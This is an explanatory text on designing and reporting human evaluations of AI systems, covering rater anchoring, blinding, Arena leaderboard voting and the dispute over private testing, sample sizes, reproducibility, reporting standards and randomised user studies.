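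Shuffling can also lower agreement, because raters who see different orders no longer make the same mistakes. Organisers who choose a protocol by kappa alone might go back to the fixed order, even though its results are less fair. They could instead show each pair twice, in opposite orders, and record a tie whenever the rater's choice changes. This doubles the work, and raters may remember their first verdict.

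### Suggestions shown before the rating

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. It matters whenever organisers save effort by asking people to review an AI system's labels instead of producing their own.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect in an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations about Covid vaccination and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form.

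The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the workers' labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a model both for adding wrong labels and for missing right ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but it scored 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions as text.

Agreement also rose. All five workers chose the same label as GPT-4 for 8% of its suggestions when they worked unaided, and for 38% when the form already highlighted the suggestions. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. An ordinary attention check would not have revealed the problem, because workers who saw suggestions passed simple comprehension questions about as often as those who did not. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers but were no faster, although they spent some of their extra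 time rating the suggestions.

Some of the workers may have followed GPT-4 because it correctly identified themes they had missed. But the number of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, and the task is so subjective that it is hard to tell how many of the extra 15 were improvements. Even if most were, the labels were no longer an independent test of GPT-4.

Raters should therefore give their own verdict before they see a suggestion, and the organisers should keep both verdicts. This saves no time, and seeing one suggestion may still influence how a rater judges the next item. Experts may resist anchoring better than the crowd workers in this experiment, but Schroeder and colleagues did not test them. The term "human-reviewed" can mean that reviewers worked independently or that they started from a model's suggestions. In an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times,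 the engineer Spurthi Tallam advises buyers of AI systems to ask which of the two happened.

### Raters who use AI

Raters can also get suggestions without telling anyone. A rater paid per item can paste two reports into a chatbot and submit its verdict as her own. The organisers have then paid for human judgement but received the chatbot's, with whatever biases it has.

The vaccination experiment shows how this might go unnoticed. Labels from Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the unaided workers' labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's. Two raters who secretly used different chatbots might therefore agree with each other more than either agreed with a rater who worked unaided. The Dawid–Skene model could then give the unaided rater too little weight.

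Organisers can forbid raters from using AI, block copying, supervise rating sessions, or ask raters to explain a few verdicts in a live conversation. Blocking copying is the weakest of these measures because a rater can photograph the screen. Supervision is stronger, but it is expensive and makes it harder to recruit busy professionals who want to work from home.

### When blinding fails

A rater who knows that a report came from a famous AI company may expect it to be good and read it more generously. If most raters think highly of the same company, they will share the bias and agree with one another. Readers often can't judge this risk because researchers don't report whether raters were blinded. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024) covers 142 evaluations, of which 29% reported blinding, 14% reported no blinding, and 56% gave no information.

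Hiding a system's name may not stop graders from recognising it, because its writing style can identify it. OpenAI's researchers noted this problem with the em dashes in GDPval. A grader who recognises a system could favour it without meaning to. Ben Shitrit and colleagues standardised the style of the answers, but their physicians knew that a person had written one of the four, so they could look for the one that seemed different.

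Organisers can test the blinding by asking raters to guess the source of each answer after they have finished rating. With one human answer among four, random guessing would find it 25% of the time, so a rate of 60% would suggest that the blinding had failed. However, some raters may assume that a person wrote the answer they liked best. If the human answer was the best, these raters would guess correctly even if they had not known its source when they rated it.

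### How Arena collects votes

Public voting leaderboards face many of these problems on a large scale. The best known is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores.

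Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. It describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Anyone can vote, as often as they like, so a few enthusiasts may have more influence than many occasional visitors. Because voters write their own requests, the leaderboard covers a wide range of things people want from AI. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to recognise a mistake.

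To limit the influence of presentation, LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the leaderboard, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model, which in logarithmic form becomes:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + effect of style differences

The style term covers answer length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The statistical model estimates each system's strength and the effects of style together from the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and its answers are usually twice as long. If the model estimates from votes across the whole site that this difference in length would give one of two equally strong systems a 60% win rate, it attributes A's lead to length and gives A and B equal scores.

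This adjustment for length cannot distinguish padding from a useful explanation. If longer answers also tend to be more complete, the adjustment will treat some of the effect of completeness as an effect of length, and the system that gives fuller answers will lose points it deserved. The adjustment also doesn't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as flattery or unjustified confidence.

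Companies can also tune a model to please voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena. Arena later said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation data, describes Maverick answering "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge also examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. This figure is a weak estimate of how often voters are wrong, because Surge has a commercial interest in criticising free public votes and its own raters may be biased too.

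### The dispute over private testing

Drawing on 2 million Arena comparisons, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could also raise their scores by choosing which results to publish. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. A company could see how all its versions scored, then release the best one and publish only its score.

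Every score includes some luck, so the highest of many scores is usually too high. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. A company that kept only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model. The score of 1052 had a margin of error of about 21 points. If a company entered 27 identical copies with that margin and independent errors, the highest score would be a little over 20 points too high on average.

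Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage for versions that differ in quality, but their results are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that every company was allowed to test privately.

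Chance inflates the top score less when the versions tested are similar than when they are independent. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related versions could need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. The number of private versions is therefore not enough to determine how much a leading score is inflated.

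Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

New votes gradually remove the effect of luck, as Arena says. But a company that tests 27 versions also learns which one Arena's voters like best, and new votes from the same kinds of people will confirm that preference. Arena considers this useful because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, but private testing does that only to the extent that voters reward quality. If they reward length and confidence, it will help companies find the version that best exploits those preferences.

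Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that models can become specialised in this way. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts resembling Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an automated judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much human voters would have preferred the retrained model.

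Willison criticised Arena for failing to address selective publication in its first responses. He argued that the practice encourages companies to game the system and hides useful information about how well their models perform. Arena has since changed some of its rules, but *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. Only publicly available models appear on the leaderboard. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, though the policy doesn't specify how many. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test and will publish the score.

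Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three per company at a time. The April rules include neither measure, so readers still cannot tell how many unpublished versions a company tested to get a high score.

### Whose preferences?

Arena's voters are self-selected, and people with different jobs may want different things from an AI system. Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI companies, found that profession significantly affected how users ranked models. For coding tasks, software engineers and non-experts preferred different model families.

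Suppose 65% of developers prefer system A to system B, but only 40% of other people do. If developers cast 80% of the votes, A will win 60% of the total. In a population where one person in ten is a developer, A would win only 42.5%. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people would make the 60% more precise but bring it no closer to 42.5%.

A demographically balanced sample is designed to prevent this. Organisers recruit participants whose mix of ages, sexes, regions and perhaps occupations matches the population's. If a group is still too small, they can give its votes more weight, although a handful of people may then have a large effect on the result. A sample can also match the population on all these traits and still differ in ways nobody measured. For example, a 70-year-old who signs up for paid online studies is probably more comfortable with technology than most people her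 age.

One advantage Arena's voters have over many paid participants is that they can ask about things they want to know. Participants who judge answers to someone else's questions may care less about whether the answers would help. Organisers can avoid this by recruiting a balanced sample and letting participants write their own requests, but this costs more than opening a website to volunteers.

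The right sample of raters depends on who will use the system. A firm choosing a coding assistant should give more weight to developers' preferences than to the public's. A health service needs the views of patients who would never visit Arena. It should report results for separate groups, because a good average could hide poor results for older patients. It also needs to check the medical facts separately.

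## How many ratings are enough, and do results repeat?

Suppose a firm wants to know what share of an AI system's tour reports are good enough to send to clients, and it can pay accountants for 1,000 yes/no ratings. They could rate 1,000 reports once each, which would cover more of the system's work, or 100 reports ten times each, which would give a more reliable judgement of each report.

### More items or more ratings per item?

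The system's average score is uncertain for two reasons. The sample may happen to contain unusually good or bad reports, and accountants may differ about the reports they see. For N items with K ratings each, the uncertainty is:

variance of the average = (item variance / N) + (residual variance / NK)

Item variance measures how much the reports really differ from one another, and residual variance measures how much ratings of the same report differ. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is roughly how far the firm's average is likely to be from the average it would get with unlimited reports and ratings. About 95% of the time, the gap is less than two standard errors.

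Suppose the item variance is 0.15 and the residual variance is 0.10. These values fit accountants who each pass half the reports and agree on 80% of them, like the pair whose kappa was 0.60.

| Reports | Ratings per report | Item term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00015 | 0.0001 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.00075 | 0.0001 | 0.029 |
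| 100 | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.0001 | 0.040 |

The residual term is the same in every row because the firm always buys 1,000 ratings. Only the item term changes, and it grows as the number of reports falls. If half the reports pass, the range for the true pass rate is about 47–53% with 1,000 reports and 42–58% with 100.

Real ratings show the same pattern. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with the same total number of ratings and found that rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

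The firm still needs a second rating for some reports to measure agreement and separate the two variances. This reduces precision only slightly. If the accountants rate 900 reports and give 100 of them a second rating, the standard error rises from 0.0158 to 0.0165.

Extra ratings per item also make more sense when items are expensive to prepare. If preparing an item costs *c* times as much as rating it, the most economical number of ratings per item is about √(*c* × residual variance / item variance). With the variances above and a *c* of 10, this is 2.6, so two or three ratings per item would be sensible. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* covers such calculations under the name generalizability theory.

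Researchers can badly overstate their precision if they count repeated ratings of the same item as separate items. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per system, for example, came from only 220 tasks. With the variances in this example, the standard error would be about 0.027, compared with 0.011 if every comparison had involved a different task.

### Working backwards from a difference

Organisers can also use a power analysis to calculate how many items they need to detect the smallest difference they care about. Suppose raters compare two systems once on each item, with no ties, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 200 items if the better system truly wins 60% of comparisons, 800 if it wins 55%, and 4,900 if it wins 52%. Halving the better system's lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

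A few hundred comparisons can show whether a new system is much better than an old one, but not which of two similar systems is better. A firm that would only switch systems for a large improvement doesn't need thousands of ratings.

### The limit set by a small panel

The formula for the standard error assumes that the raters' personal differences average out. If the same five accountants do all the work, their strictness affects every part of the result, and more reports will not remove it. A third term accounts for this:

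between-rater variance / number of raters

For the HealthBench physicians, differences between raters accounted for 0.0043 of a total variance of about 0.18, or 2.4%. With five such raters, the third term is 0.0043 / 5 = 0.00086, so the standard error cannot fall below about 0.03 however many items the organisers add.

If five accountants share the 1,000 reports equally, the total standard error is therefore 0.033 instead of 0.016. Adding another 1,000 reports would lower it only to 0.031, while sharing the original 1,000 among 20 accountants would lower it to 0.022 with no extra ratings. Variation between raters, which looked negligible in the HealthBench data, can thus become the main source of error when the panel is small.

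The third term matters most for claims about one system, such as "half its reports are good enough". Strictness cancels out when the same accountants rate two systems, but an accountant can still affect the comparison if she dislikes something that only one system does, such as putting the foreign tax in a footnote.

### Forest vs Tree

In *Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) conclude that adding raters per item is often more effective than adding items. This seems to contradict the advice to favour items. Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one, three or five raters per item is often too few, and that reliable results often take more than ten.

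The researchers used a simulator because collecting enough real ratings would have cost too much. They fitted it to five datasets in which several people had judged each item. One contained toxic comments on social media, another contained chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, and a third contained material that people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. The last two contained the same 2,000 tweets about jobs, but raters answered a different question in each dataset.

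The simulator produced human ratings and answers from two AI systems. System A answered the same way as the people, while system B had errors added, so A was better by design. The researchers tested whether a given number of items and raters was enough to detect the difference. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 raters per item.

The best design depended on the measure used to score the systems. One was accuracy, the share of items on which a system's most common answer matched the majority of raters. Another was total variation, which compares the full spread of answers. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and a system calls it toxic in 90% of its answers, that is a match on accuracy but a gap of 30 percentage points on total variation.

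The table shows the smallest budget that detected the difference, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
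| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five datasets, so Korn and Welty's warning about low numbers of raters is too broad. The exception had 12 possible answers, so a few raters may not produce a clear majority.

Accuracy favours more items partly because a majority vote hides occasional errors. The simulated systems also answered each item several times, and as the number of answers grew, system B's errors were outvoted more often and it caught up with system A. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, A scored higher than B in 86% of runs with 2,500 comments and one rating each, 65% with 250 comments and ten ratings each, and 23% with ten comments and 250 ratings each.

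Total variation needs more raters because a handful of people often misrepresent how opinion is split. Suppose 60% of accountants would pass a tour report, and a system predicts exactly that. If the organisers ask one accountant, the observed share is either 0% or 100%, so the system seems wrong by 48 points on average. With five accountants, the average apparent error is 17 points, and with 50 it is between five and six. Adding reports doesn't solve this, because overestimates and underestimates both count as errors and don't cancel.

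This also explains why the study doesn't contradict the worked example. The firm wanted an average pass rate, and errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so ten ratings per report would be more than it needed. If it wanted to know whether a system can predict which reports will divide the profession, it would need many accountants per report, possibly more than ten.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion for numerical ratings. It found that even five to ten responses per item were not enough for many common measures, and that collecting as many as 100 per item could be a better use of a fixed budget.

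However, the numbers in the table are not safe to copy directly. The best designs for total variation used about eight comments, six conversations or, in the last row, a single tweet, as dividing the ratings by the raters shows. A few items may be enough to expose errors that are spread evenly across a system's output. But a real system might fail mainly on tours with foreign tax, and a sample of six reports might not include any such tour. Pandita and colleagues did not test different patterns of error or check their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

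The choice of statistical test mattered too. The table is based on p-values, which measure how surprising a difference would be if the systems were equally good. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence intervals instead, total variation did best with one to ten raters per item. More than ten raters per item is a reasonable starting point for studying the spread of opinion, but not a general rule.

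These simulations also treated each rating as independent of the ratings on other items, although real raters usually judge many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by tracking who gave each rating. For the toxic comments, which the original raters had judged in batches of 20, the total number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. As with small panels, the reason is that ten ratings from one person carry less information than ten ratings from ten people.

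### Rerunning published evaluations

A small standard error means that a result should be stable if someone repeats the study in the same way, but the only direct check is to repeat it. In the ReproHum project, research teams rerun published human evaluations of language technology.

In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) reran part of a 2020 study of systems that explain fact-checking verdicts. For each of 40 inputs, their raters ranked one reference explanation and two from AI systems by coverage. The results differed slightly from the originals but supported the main conclusions.

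*With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a rerun of an evaluation of software that detects missing or added content in translations. The team repeated only the English–German half because it could not find suitable raters for English–Chinese. The main claims held up overall, but some results differed even though the team used the same data, interface and guidelines.

These two reruns are encouraging, but they are too few to show how often the results of human evaluations repeat. Other reruns have gone less well. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists one, of a text simplification system, in which both human scores were worse than in the original study. Many evaluations may also be impossible to repeat. In the title of a 2023 paper, Belz and colleagues listed three obstacles: "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental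 flaws".

A rerun with the same items is also a fairly easy test to pass. If two teams each collect ten ratings for the same 100 tour reports, any difference between their averages comes from the raters. With the residual variance of 0.10, and ignoring the small-panel term, the typical difference would be only 0.014. If each team draws its own 100 reports, the typical difference is 0.057, four times as large. A successful rerun on the original 40 fact-checking inputs therefore gives little evidence of whether the systems would rank the same way on 40 new ones.

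Researchers should also decide beforehand whether repeating the result means getting the same ranking of systems or the same scores.

### Small panels in health care

Health care studies often use panels so small that their results are hard to repeat. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a 2026 review by Yang, Ko and Woo in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers 71 studies in which people judged AI answers. In most of the review, "reliability" means the trustworthiness of the answers, not the consistency of the raters. The reviewers did not rerun any of the studies.

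According to the review's tables, 47 of the 71 studies had five raters or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. If raters differed as much as the HealthBench physicians, the small number of raters alone would produce a standard error of about 0.046 with two raters and 0.066 with one. Those errors are large for a claim such as "90% of a chatbot's answers are safe."

The studies were also hard to compare because they used the same words for different things. "Usefulness" could mean what the reviewers classed as relevance, completeness or clarity. Five studies did not define their criteria. In some studies, clinicians judged whether patients would find an answer understandable or empathetic, although patients could judge this better.

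The AI system's answers can also vary from one attempt to the next, but only eight of the 71 studies checked for this. If a study collects only one answer per question, its results might not repeat even if the same physicians graded the new answers by the same standards.

Yang and colleagues found that the most common limitation the studies acknowledged was the subjectivity of human judgement. Among clinical studies, the second most common was having too few raters. The reviewers recommend clearer definitions and rater training, but these don't replace a larger panel, because two well-trained physicians can still share an unusual standard.

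### What research papers leave out

Readers can allow for a small panel only if the paper reports its size. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers that used people to evaluate long-form text from AI systems, all from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They checked each paper for 20 pieces of information needed to interpret or repeat the evaluation, and gave credit for any information on an item, even if it was inadequate.

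Half the papers reported seven items or fewer, and none reported all 20.

| Information | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence | 9% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

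More than half the papers reported no figure for agreement between raters. Some had none to report because they used only one rater, or because their raters settled every verdict by discussion instead of judging independently. But even among papers with more than one rater, only 51% reported agreement.

Reporting of agreement may have improved. *Evaluation of Text Generation* cites a 2019 review in which 18% of 135 papers included an analysis of agreement. *LongEval* (2023) surveyed 44 papers on summarising long texts and found that 12 (27%) included one. The three surveys covered different kinds of papers, so the rise to 46% only suggests an improvement.

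Among studies that reported their size, the medians were three raters and 170 items. If those items were pairwise comparisons with one rating each, a system would need a true win rate of about 61% to have an 80% chance of a significant result, and smaller improvements would be more likely to be missed. Because none of the papers reported a power analysis, readers often cannot tell whether "no significant difference" means that two systems were about equally good or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

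Mei and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their own readings. They tested agreement on only five papers, where three of the readers matched the lead authors' verdicts on 81% of yes/no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Their percentages are therefore approximate. They also offer a model paragraph to show how briefly researchers can report such details, but it gives different figures for yes/no questions, with 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54. Published agreement figures are hard to check without the underlying ratings.

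### What a report should disclose

AI companies' reports on new models often include the results of human grading. STREAM is a standard for these reports, like those medical journals have for reporting randomised trials. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version, described in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, but the researchers think much of it applies to other fields.

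When people grade a model's answers, STREAM recommends describing the graders and the grading process, and reporting how much the graders agreed. The firm with the tour reports could cover all three in a few lines.

| STREAM item | Possible disclosure for the tour reports |
|---|---|
| Graders | 20 accountants with at least five years' experience of touring, paid by the hour |
| Grading process | Each gave 50 yes/no ratings without knowing which system wrote the reports. They covered 900 reports and rated 100 of them twice. |
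| Agreement | Two accountants gave the same verdict on 80 of those 100 reports before any discussion (kappa 0.60) |

Under the STREAM checklist, a company that uses an automated judge should report which model it used, how the grading worked, and whether anyone compared the judge's grades with those of human graders or another automated judge. Other items cover the number of test questions, how the company created the grading criteria, the uncertainty of the results, and any notable disagreements over how to interpret them.

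STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. A company could score well by stating clearly that it used two unqualified graders who rarely agreed. Such a report is still useful because readers would know not to rely on the result.

The checklist's question about agreement also allows vague answers. Readers who saw only "71%" for GDPval, for example, would not know that near misses received half credit. Companies should name the statistic, give the number of items it is based on, and say whether the graders had already discussed their verdicts.

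Publishing the individual ratings would be better still, with an anonymous code for each rater that stays the same across items. Other researchers could then calculate the small-panel term, try a different rule for ties, or check whether one unusual rater changed the result. This is still rare. Only two of the 44 papers in *LongEval* released their raw human ratings.

When details of a chemical or biological test could help someone cause harm, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company leave them out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The public report would then include a statement from that body.

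## How is a user study of an AI system designed?

A user study measures what people achieve with an AI system, which ratings of the system's output don't show. Suppose an audit firm wants to know whether an AI assistant would help its junior analysts find errors in clients' accounts. It could run a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the assistant. If it instead compared analysts who already use the assistant with those who don't, the users might find more errors only because they are keener or better at their jobs.

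### Choosing the comparison

"Does the assistant help?" is too vague to test, so the firm needs to choose the people, the task, the alternative and the measure of success. It might ask how many more of the 20 errors planted in a set of accounts junior analysts find in three hours with the assistant and internet search than with internet search alone. This comparison measures the effect of having access to the assistant, which is what the firm would be paying for. That effect will probably be smaller than the effect of using the assistant, because some analysts will ignore it.

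The participants should resemble the people the firm wants to learn about, but recruiting them can be expensive. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. One of them studied legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Accountancy students would be cheaper for the audit firm too, but the assistant might help them much more or much less than it helps working analysts.

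The control condition can change the answer just as much. Suppose the firm tries three conditions and gets these results:

| What analysts could use | Errors found, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The accounts alone | 8 |
| Internet search | 11 |
| Internet search and the AI assistant | 13 |

The assistant seems to help people find five more errors than they would with no tools, but search alone accounts for three of them. The firm's analysts already have search, so the firm would be paying for a gain of two. If the analysts also use a free chatbot at work, even two is too high, and the control group should have the chatbot. Similarly, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had ordinary internet access, because people who want to misuse biology can already search the web.

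The two groups should differ only in their access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts methods from fields such as medicine and economics, recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the control group. If only the AI group had a better spreadsheet viewer, for example, the viewer rather than the AI might explain that group's better results.

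### What random assignment secures

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, such as how patient participants are or how well they slept. If the group with the assistant does better by more than chance could plausibly explain, access to the assistant is the likely cause.

A single random split can still produce uneven groups. If ten of the firm's 20 analysts are strong, there is about an 18% chance that one group gets at least seven of them. The firm can reduce this risk by testing everyone first, sorting them into bands by accounting skill and experience with AI, and randomising within each band. The guidelines recommend this for trials with fewer than 500 people.

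Even in a randomised trial, the analysts may not be typical of their profession, and some may drop out. If those who struggle without the assistant leave early, the remaining control group will look stronger and the assistant less useful. Analysts also know whether they have the assistant, so those without it may try harder to prove a point or become discouraged.

The firm can blind the scorers even though it can't blind the analysts. It could have each analyst fill in a form with the line number, the correct amount and a short reason, so that a chatbot's style is unlikely to show. Two accountants who don't know who had the assistant would then score the forms in random order. They need a rule for false alarms, because an analyst who flags every line will find all 20 errors.

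### Registration and sample size

Before the first session, the firm should register its plan on a public site that records the date. The plan should name one main outcome, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the method of analysis. Otherwise the firm could measure several outcomes, such as speed, confidence and tidiness, and report whichever came out best. If the assistant had no effect and the firm tested 12 unrelated outcomes at the usual 0.05 threshold, it would have a 46% chance of at least one "significant" result.

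The guidelines go further and set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, on the grounds that early results in a young field set precedents and that researchers have many ways to analyse the same data. If only one in ten tested effects is real, and trials have an 80% chance of detecting a real one, 36% of positive results will be false at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 5% at 0.005.

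The drawback is that trials have to be larger. Suppose analysts' scores have a standard deviation of four errors. Without better evidence, the guidelines advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which here means 1.2 to 1.6 errors. For an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, the firm would need roughly these numbers:

| True gain | Analysts per group at 0.05 | Analysts per group at 0.005 |
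|---|---|---|
| 1.2 errors | 175 | 300 |
| 1.6 errors | 100 | 170 |

Few trials are this large. The 16 studies that the practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues, 15 of them randomised, had a median of 110 participants and ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. With 110 analysts in two equal groups and a true gain of 1.6 errors, the firm would have about a 55% chance of a significant result at 0.05 and less than a 25% chance at 0.005. A trial of this size that passed the stricter threshold would also exaggerate the benefit, because passing requires an estimated gain of about 2.2 errors or more, which is above the true 1.6.

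A small trial of whether AI helps people do something dangerous could easily miss a real effect, and a developer could present the result as reassuring. The guidelines offer some protection because researchers are expected to report the effect size with its confidence interval and to grade the evidence instead of calling it significant or not. The guidelines also allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

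Testing analysts before the trial can reduce the number needed for the same precision. If their scores on an earlier set of accounts have a correlation of 0.7 with their trial scores, adjusting for the earlier scores would cut the number needed per group from 170 to fewer than 90.

The 0.005 threshold is one of 33 guidelines that the researchers organise under five principles. A trial should measure what it claims to measure, show that AI caused the difference, specify who the result applies to, use sound statistics, and let others check the work. The guidelines include a template for claims that covers most of these principles. The firm might write that, in a three-hour session, access to the assistant caused its junior analysts to find an estimated two more errors out of 20 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.9) than they would have with internet search alone. It should add that claims about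 other analysts, tasks or models need further evidence.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. They accept that some teams will find the full set demanding, but doubt that a lighter version would work, because the guidelines depend on one another.

### Assigning people or tasks

The firm could also have every analyst check one set of accounts with the assistant and another without it, in random order. The firm then compares each analyst with herself, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If the analysts' two scores have a correlation of 0.7, about 55 analysts would be enough to detect a gain of 1.6 errors at the 0.005 threshold, compared with 340 split into two separate groups. But an analyst who sees the assistant check for duplicate invoices may start checking for them when she works without it, which would make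 the assistant look less useful than it is.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into a different problem when it compared each person's work with and without AI. In a study that began in August 2025, 57 experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed AI for some and forbade it for others. When surveyed, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks its estimate of the benefit is too low. Other programmers refused to take part, and METR's decision to cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

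Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or without AI would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But METR expects that even more enthusiasts would refuse to join, and the trial would need more people for the same precision. METR could also give everyone fixed tasks. The audit firm does this by supplying the accounts, although planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those in real clients' books.

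Analysts may also share what they learn from the assistant with colleagues in the same office, which would help the control group. The firm could prevent this by assigning whole offices to one group or the other, but colleagues tend to resemble one another, so each extra analyst from an office adds less information. With ten analysts per office and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within offices, the firm would need nearly twice as many analysts as it would if it assigned them individually.

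### Threats particular to AI

In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 experts they had invited. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how trials inside those companies go wrong. The practitioners still described several problems that a drug trial would rarely face.

An AI system can change during the trial. One practitioner planning a cybersecurity experiment saw a model begin to refuse more requests and could not get the earlier version back. If an update reaches only some participants, people in the same group are no longer testing the same product. If it reaches everyone at once, the trial can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. The practitioners suggest that the developer keep one version fixed until the trial ends. The researchers then depend on a company that may have a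 stake in the result, and customers may meanwhile be using a different version.

People in the control group may use AI anyway. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its control participants did so. The researchers had direct evidence for 6% and inferred the other 7% from sudden jumps in the length of participants' text. As a result, AI use differed between the two groups by only about 70 percentage points.

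Suppose the audit firm has the same problem, and using the assistant helps an analyst find two more errors. The groups' averages will differ by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 errors. The guidelines recommend keeping everyone in their original group and reporting this smaller figure as the main result, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. Dividing 1.4 by 0.7 gives the effect of using the assistant, as long as access affects only the analysts whose use of AI it changes. The firm would need about twice as many analysts to detect a difference of 1.4 errors as to detect a difference of two. If it instead removed the control analysts who used AI, the control group could look too strong, because those analysts may be the ones who were struggling most.

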